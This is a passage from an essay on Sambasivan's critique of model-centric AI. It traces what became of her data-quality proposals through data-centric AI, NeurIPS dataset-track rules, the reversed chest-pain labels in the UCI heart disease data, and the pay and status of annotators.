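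### From neglected data to "model centrism"

While these papers were appearing, Sambasivan began to make a broader complaint, which she presented at the University of Washington in October 2021, when she was still at Google. By early 2022 she had left the company, and she gave versions of the talk at Georgia Tech, as *The Myopia of Model Centrism*, and at the University of Chicago, as *All Equation, No Human* (2022), which was also the title of an essay she published that year.

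Model centrism, as she uses the term, means treating the model as the real achievement and its performance as the measure of success. One result is neglected data, and another is that developers reduce domain experts to data-entry operators. A third result concerns fairness. She argues that the field's assumptions about fairness and accountability do not carry over outside the West. Thakkar and colleagues connect this to data with the example of ImageNet, a dataset central to computer vision. More than 45 per cent of its images came from the US, and a photograph of a North Indian bride was labelled "costume" and "performance art", while an American bride was labelled correctly.

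In the 2021 paper, the main trouble with poor data is that the AI system fails, so a team could in principle succeed by fixing the data. In the talks, Sambasivan made a broader argument that brittle AI systems end up displacing complex arrangements that already worked. Even a perfect dataset would not answer that objection, because a clinic or a patrol might have been better off without the model.

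Her interviews with developers support the complaints about data and expertise, but they cannot establish the claim about displacement. For that, researchers would have to show that a clinic or patrol worked well before the AI system arrived and worse afterwards.

### Stricter standards and the people who must meet them

Better data usually means more work for somebody. If a conference demands to know which camera took each eye scan, the researcher will ask the hospital, and a nurse may have to type in the details between patients. One health-care practitioner in the 2021 study warned of the "human cost" when a clinician enters data and gives less attention to the patient. The same practitioner found that data quality improved when field partners could see live indicators of it as they worked. A manager could use those indicators to help workers, but could also use them to monitor workers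 and dock their pay.

The annotation firms show how this can go wrong. Their clients' concern for quality led to repeated inspection, periodic exams and, at one client, hidden test questions. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli traced the history of a data team at an AI startup in India and found that as the company turned data work into fixed rules and procedures, it valued the work less, and the young people doing it lost skills. Written standards make work easier to check and workers easier to replace, so a programme that wants both strict standards and respect for data workers has to deal with this conflict.

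Sambasivan and her co-authors argue that the duties should fall mainly on the people with power. Thakkar and colleagues would hold developers and the organisations that supply data accountable for a model's results, and consider it unfair to hold health workers or stewards accountable. Superiors would be expected to give the workers feedback, and officials to cut duplicate forms. Before demanding more transparency, an organisation would ask what information each group needs and who should provide it. Health workers would also get something useful in return, such as an automatically generated list of households due for a visit, which most of them compiled by hand.

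Wang and colleagues would extend documentation to cover how a firm recruits, trains and evaluates its annotators. A client could then review the working conditions behind a dataset as well as its contents. They also want firms to create career paths for annotators and to describe skills such as attention to detail and fast learning so that other employers recognise them. Together with co-creation, these proposals would give data workers some say in the standards they have to meet.

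The obstacle is cost. All 12 practitioners who bought or used annotated data ranked quality and cost as their top two concerns, and most knew almost nothing about who did the labelling. A firm that paid for overtime and kept its annotators for years would have to charge more, and could lose clients to one that did neither. Thakkar and colleagues acknowledged that workers have too little power to enforce such duties themselves. Wang and colleagues looked partly to regulation, and welcomed a 2021 Chinese draft rule that would require platforms to protect the pay and hours of workers they schedule by algorithm. Whether the rule would cover annotators depended on how they were employed, and nobody yet knew how regulation or documentation would affect their work.

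## Data-centric AI and what became of her proposals, 2021–2026

In 2021, the year Sambasivan's interview study appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Ng began campaigning for "data-centric AI". The survey *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes Ng's use of the term as meaning the systematic engineering of the data behind an AI system. Ng and colleagues launched a contest in which entrants could raise their scores only by improving the data.

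*The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (Jarrahi, Memariani and Guha, 2023) describes the method as a loop. The team trains a model and looks for the sources of its errors in the data, such as rare cases with too few examples or annotators who followed different rules. It then collects, relabels or generates data to fix these problems, compares the new dataset with the old one, and trains again. The paper's example is a model that detects infections caught in intensive care. If 30 of 1,000 patients in the records are infected, a model that calls everybody uninfected is 97 per cent accurate but detects no infections. A data-centric team would first add more records of infected patients, whereas a model-centric team might try another algorithm.

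Data excellence involves many of the same practices, including documentation, consistent labelling and regular contact with domain experts. The two programmes differ on how to judge data quality. Jarrahi and colleagues call the model's performance "the ultimate measure of data quality", but Sambasivan's argument depends on performance sometimes being misleading. The team with the poaching model could have repeated this loop many times and seen its score rise on patrol records that left out most of the poaching. Jarrahi and colleagues partly guard against this by also calling for data that covers real conditions and harder tests devised by domain experts.

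Data-centric AI and Sambasivan's proposals also serve different people. Data-centric AI is mainly advice to a development team, which benefits by getting a better product. Landing AI, Ng's computer-vision company, reported higher accuracy and shorter development times. Sambasivan also addressed conferences, employers and universities, and wanted the nurses, patrollers and annotators to benefit too.

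### What the movement took from her work

Jarrahi and colleagues cite the 2021 study for the idea of data cascades and for several of their remedies. They also cite the deskilling study when they complain that developers undervalue annotators, and they call for fair pay and more meaningful work for crowdworkers. So at least part of the movement addressed labour. They say less about power, and do not explain what would make a project pay workers fairly when a cheaper supplier is available. Sambasivan and her co-authors did not fully answer that question either.

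The emphasis changes more in the survey. Zha and colleagues warn that undervaluing data quality can trigger cascades, whereas Sambasivan had written about undervalued data work. They describe human participation as a trade-off between using less labour and matching human intentions more closely, and favour methods that seldom consult people when there is a lot of data and little money. This is sensible advice for an engineer on a budget, but it treats annotators as a cost to reduce, and a project could follow it perfectly and leave them worse off.

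It is unclear whether either Ng or Sambasivan influenced the other. Ng gave a talk in 2021 on moving from model-centric to data-centric AI, and Sambasivan was lecturing against "model centrism" by that October. Their circles did overlap, since Praveen Paritosh, who co-wrote the 2021 study, also co-wrote the proposal for DataPerf, a set of benchmarks for work on data. Its tasks include building training sets, finding faults in data and estimating the value of particular data. Jarrahi and colleagues describe data-centric AI as the culmination of many earlier efforts, which fits the evidence better than tracing it to a single source.

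### A place to publish datasets

Sambasivan and colleagues had asked conferences to treat research on data as mainstream. NeurIPS made the most visible change when it opened its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021. According to one of Sambasivan's speaker biographies, her work motivated the track. The organisers, Vanschoren and Yeung, opened their announcement with "There are no good models without good data", citing her paper. They also cited another critique of datasets and pointed to the conference's shortage of papers on datasets, so her work was probably one of several motives.

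The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174, as Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues note in *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024). Submissions reached 1,995 in 2025. The track also became more selective. In 2024 it accepted 25.3 per cent of papers, almost the same as the main conference's 25.8 per cent, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

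These totals include papers on benchmarks and methods, so they overstate the growth in datasets. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) counts only papers devoted to presenting a dataset. It found 232 between 2021 and 2023, or about 77 a year, whereas NeurIPS had previously accepted fewer than five a year. The conference's overall growth is unlikely to account for a fifteenfold increase. Researchers evidently responded once they had somewhere prestigious to publish, but these counts don't show whether their employers also promote them for it.

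The NeurIPS track mostly rewards datasets that exist largely to compare models. NeurIPS reported that 84 per cent of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation, and that interest in testing large language models was growing. Sambasivan's interviewees mostly needed other kinds of data, such as reliable records from a particular clinic or reserve.

In 2026 the organisers renamed the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks Track the Evaluations & Datasets Track. NeurIPS (2026) explained that datasets remain central, but no longer as "endpoints in themselves". Authors must state which claims a dataset can support, under what assumptions and with what limitations. This makes them think about validity, as the Data Excellence Workshop had wanted, but it also means that they must justify a dataset by its use in evaluation. The organisers also partly reversed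 an earlier concession, which had let reviewers know who had written each paper. Under the NeurIPS rules for 2026, papers are anonymous by default and authors must request an exception.

Reviewers still lack good ways to judge data. The 2025 chairs observed that a dataset is seldom "technically incorrect" in the way an algorithm can be, so review scores tend to be high and close together. They also wanted shared methods for assessing coverage and representativeness, much as Sambasivan and colleagues had in 2021. In a survey after the 2025 round, 11 per cent of the reviewers who replied had judged datasets from the papers alone. Only 155 of 2,680 reviewers replied, and conscientious reviewers were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may be higher.

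### Documentation that a computer can write

Since 2025 the track has required every new dataset to come with a file in Croissant, a machine-readable metadata format. The file lists details such as the dataset's creators, licence, files and the type of value in each column. Hugging Face, Kaggle and other platforms that host datasets generate most of it automatically when somebody uploads the data.

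Hospitals often can't upload their datasets, so Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Baker*, built a tool that creates the documentation file on the hospital's own computers. It took at most 33 seconds in their tests, compared with 15 to 30 minutes by hand. This weakens the old objection that documentation takes too long, but only for the parts that a program can read from the files. The tool can detect that a column contains whole numbers, for example, but a person still has to supply what the numbers mean.

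Authors have been slower to do the parts that need judgement. Croissant has "Responsible AI" fields for information such as how the data was collected and what biases it may have, but few authors filled them in for 2025. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) made a minimal set of them compulsory. Submissions without them are flagged during review.

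Audits suggest that conference rules improve documentation, though unevenly. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data* found that 61 per cent of the NeurIPS dataset papers described how the authors had validated their annotations, compared with 30 per cent in data journals. Bhardwaj and colleagues assessed datasets from the track's first three years against 18 criteria drawn from library and archival practice. Among the 30 datasets in the final round, the best-documented met 86 per cent of the minimum standards and the worst met 39 per cent. Weak points included ethical considerations and data management plans. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* found that the origins of datasets were often unclear because authors described filtering and curation ambiguously.

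The record was worse outside the conference. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence over 70 per cent of the time and had licensing error rates above 50 per cent.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) criticizes the NeurIPS rules for not measuring the quality of the data itself, since even complete documentation only describes a dataset. The text of Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring the data used to develop high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. People still have to find those errors, which can take decades.

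### The reversed labels in the UCI heart disease data

The University of California, Irvine (UCI) hosts a repository of datasets that students and researchers use for practice and testing. Its heart disease data came from four medical centres in the 1980s. One column records the type of chest pain, and the documentation gives four codes: 1 for typical angina, 2 for atypical angina, 3 for other pain and 4 for "asymptomatic", or no chest pain. Typical angina is pain behind the breastbone that comes on with exertion and eases with rest. It predicts coronary artery disease more strongly than the other types of pain do.

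Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, showed that the codes run in the opposite order to the one documented. If the documentation were correct, 73 per cent of the Cleveland patients without chest pain would have had the disease, compared with 30 per cent of those with typical angina, which contradicts basic cardiology. The raw records from Budapest include the three features that define typical angina. Of the 123 patients there with code 4 and complete records, 118 had all three features and the other five had two.

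The Cleveland file lacks these details, so Pattabhi compared it with the study that Cleveland doctors published in 1986. That study gave 16 percentages for patients by sex, disease and type of pain. The reversed codes reproduce 15 of them, while the documented codes reproduce none. The remaining figure, 27 per cent of 34 people, does not match any whole number of patients.

The same study shows why no benchmark revealed the mistake. The doctors had fitted a formula in which a higher score means a greater chance of disease. Leaving out age and sex, which do not change, it is:

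score = −2.29 − 1.10 × pain

Here pain runs from 1 for typical angina to 4 for none. If the file stores it backwards, then pain = 5 − code, and the formula becomes:

score = −2.29 − 1.10 × (5 − code) = −7.79 + 1.10 × code

Pattabhi fitted the model to the stored codes and got −7.77 and +1.10, the same result apart from rounding. Every patient gets the same score either way, so the accuracy is identical, but the model now appears to have learned that patients without chest pain are in the most danger.

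The wrong labels were in use by March 1990, when a researcher prepared a version of the Cleveland file with words in place of numbers. They spread to two other large dataset collections, OpenML and the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, and to two Kaggle copies with about 400,000 downloads in total. Another popular Kaggle copy changed some of the codes and reversed the column recording who had the disease, so its users could make different errors.

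To find out whether the error had reached published research, Pattabhi searched for papers that used a popular method to explain a model's predictions on this data, drew a random sample of 150, and was able to read 124. Of these, 32 stated whether a named type of chest pain raised or lowered the risk, and 25 got it wrong. The documentation caused the mistake in 22 cases. Nine of those papers gave a medical reason for the backwards result. One conceded that the result might seem counterintuitive, then described asymptomatic pain as the most severe type. None of the 124 papers identified the error.

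Pattabhi alone classified the papers, and the search required the word "asymptomatic", so the error rate in the wider literature may be lower. The evidence for the reversal doesn't depend on that sample.

The error can also affect predictions when a language model reads the labels. Pattabhi gave three small models each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain, and measured how often they ranked a patient with the disease above one without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent. One model scored 79 per cent with the correct labels and 46 per cent with the documented ones. When the models received all 13 facts about each patient, the harm was much smaller, and one model's score hardly changed.

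This case strongly supports Sambasivan's claim that goodness-of-fit can hide bad data for a long time. It supports her explanation less, because the error is at least 36 years old and nobody knows whether the low status of data work or a simple slip caused it. Rewards may help explain why the error survived, since thousands of people had a reason to report a higher score on this data but few had any to ask a cardiologist about it. Pattabhi did the work independently and without funding.

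The case also exposes a weakness in the reforms, because the dataset had documentation but it was wrong. A Croissant file would have reproduced the mistake, while a heart specialist who looked at the figures could have spotted it. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes that repositories review datasets before release, collect users' reports of faults afterwards, and borrow reviewers from a network of experts, because no repository can employ a specialist in every subject. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark that began as a collection of documents for a legal case, concludes that checking a dataset takes far less effort during construction, and that the community will generally not do it later.

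### Has scale made the complaint out of date?

AI development has changed considerably since Sambasivan's interviews in 2020. Large models now learn from vast, noisy collections, AI systems label and generate data, and the leading laboratories spend heavily on data. Zha and colleagues point out that OpenAI made only minor changes to GPT-2's design to produce GPT-3, and put its effort into a much larger, high-quality dataset. The companies building the largest models now seem to consider data important.

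*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* helps show what scale has and has not solved. Between April and June 2026, the researchers interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations for 45 to 60 minutes each. Nine interviewees worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, and the rest worked on telecoms, industrial automation, data services and large general-purpose models.

Scale helps most with random mistakes, which, unlike omissions, tend to cancel out over millions of examples. One participant managed a team analysing crash data from a fleet of vehicles. The team could study 10,000 crashes and think it understood them, but the most violent crashes destroy the equipment that records them. The missing 10 per cent accounted for 95 per cent of the fatal accidents. Another 10,000 crashes recorded in the same way would have the same gap, just as more patrols along the same roads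 would miss the same poachers.

Using AI to check labels has a similar limit. An engineer on a driving project trained a model on human annotations, then picked out the sequences where the model's output differed most from the labels and sent them back for correction. This caught mistakes on a scale no human team could match. However, the model was trained on the same kind of annotations, so it could miss any error the annotators made consistently.

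Participants had mixed experiences with synthetic data. One warned that examples generated from a few real ones all cluster around the originals and reveal little about difficult cases at the boundary between two categories. Another trusted computer-generated distance measurements more than real ones taken outdoors, which were unreliable. Synthetic data can therefore be better than collected data, provided that someone knows the subject well enough to judge when it is.

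The researchers studied sixteen people, chosen for their experience and partly through referrals, so their findings do not show how common these problems are. They did not study pay, promotion or status, so the findings do not test Sambasivan's explanation either. One finding does count against it. Defects spread even in organisations with mature development practices, because data becomes very hard to trace once a model has absorbed it, and better rewards would not solve that technical problem.

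### Spending on data and the standing of data workers

A company can value data highly without valuing the people who make it. Suppose it pays 500 annotators $2,000 a year each, or $1 million in total, and then replaces them with 20 doctors who earn $150,000 each, or $3 million in total. Spending on data has tripled and average pay has risen 75-fold, but all 500 annotators have lost their jobs and none received a raise.

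The figures are invented, but their direction matches LIRNEasia's 2025 account of data work moving towards well-paid specialists in high-wage countries. Sambasivan's complaint about status applies much less to those specialists. It still applies to people like the annotators she helped to interview in India, who had engineering degrees but almost no way into better jobs. If AI takes over the simpler labelling, such workers may also have less power to bargain over the remaining work.

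Conferences have some influence over how researchers report data work. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked authors to disclose what they had paid crowdworkers. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) found that 26 of that year's 48 papers using crowdsourcing did so, compared with 4 of 34 the year before. The checklist also asked about ethical review, but the share of papers that discussed it hardly changed. On pay, the checklist asked only for the terms, so an author could disclose a very low wage and still comply.
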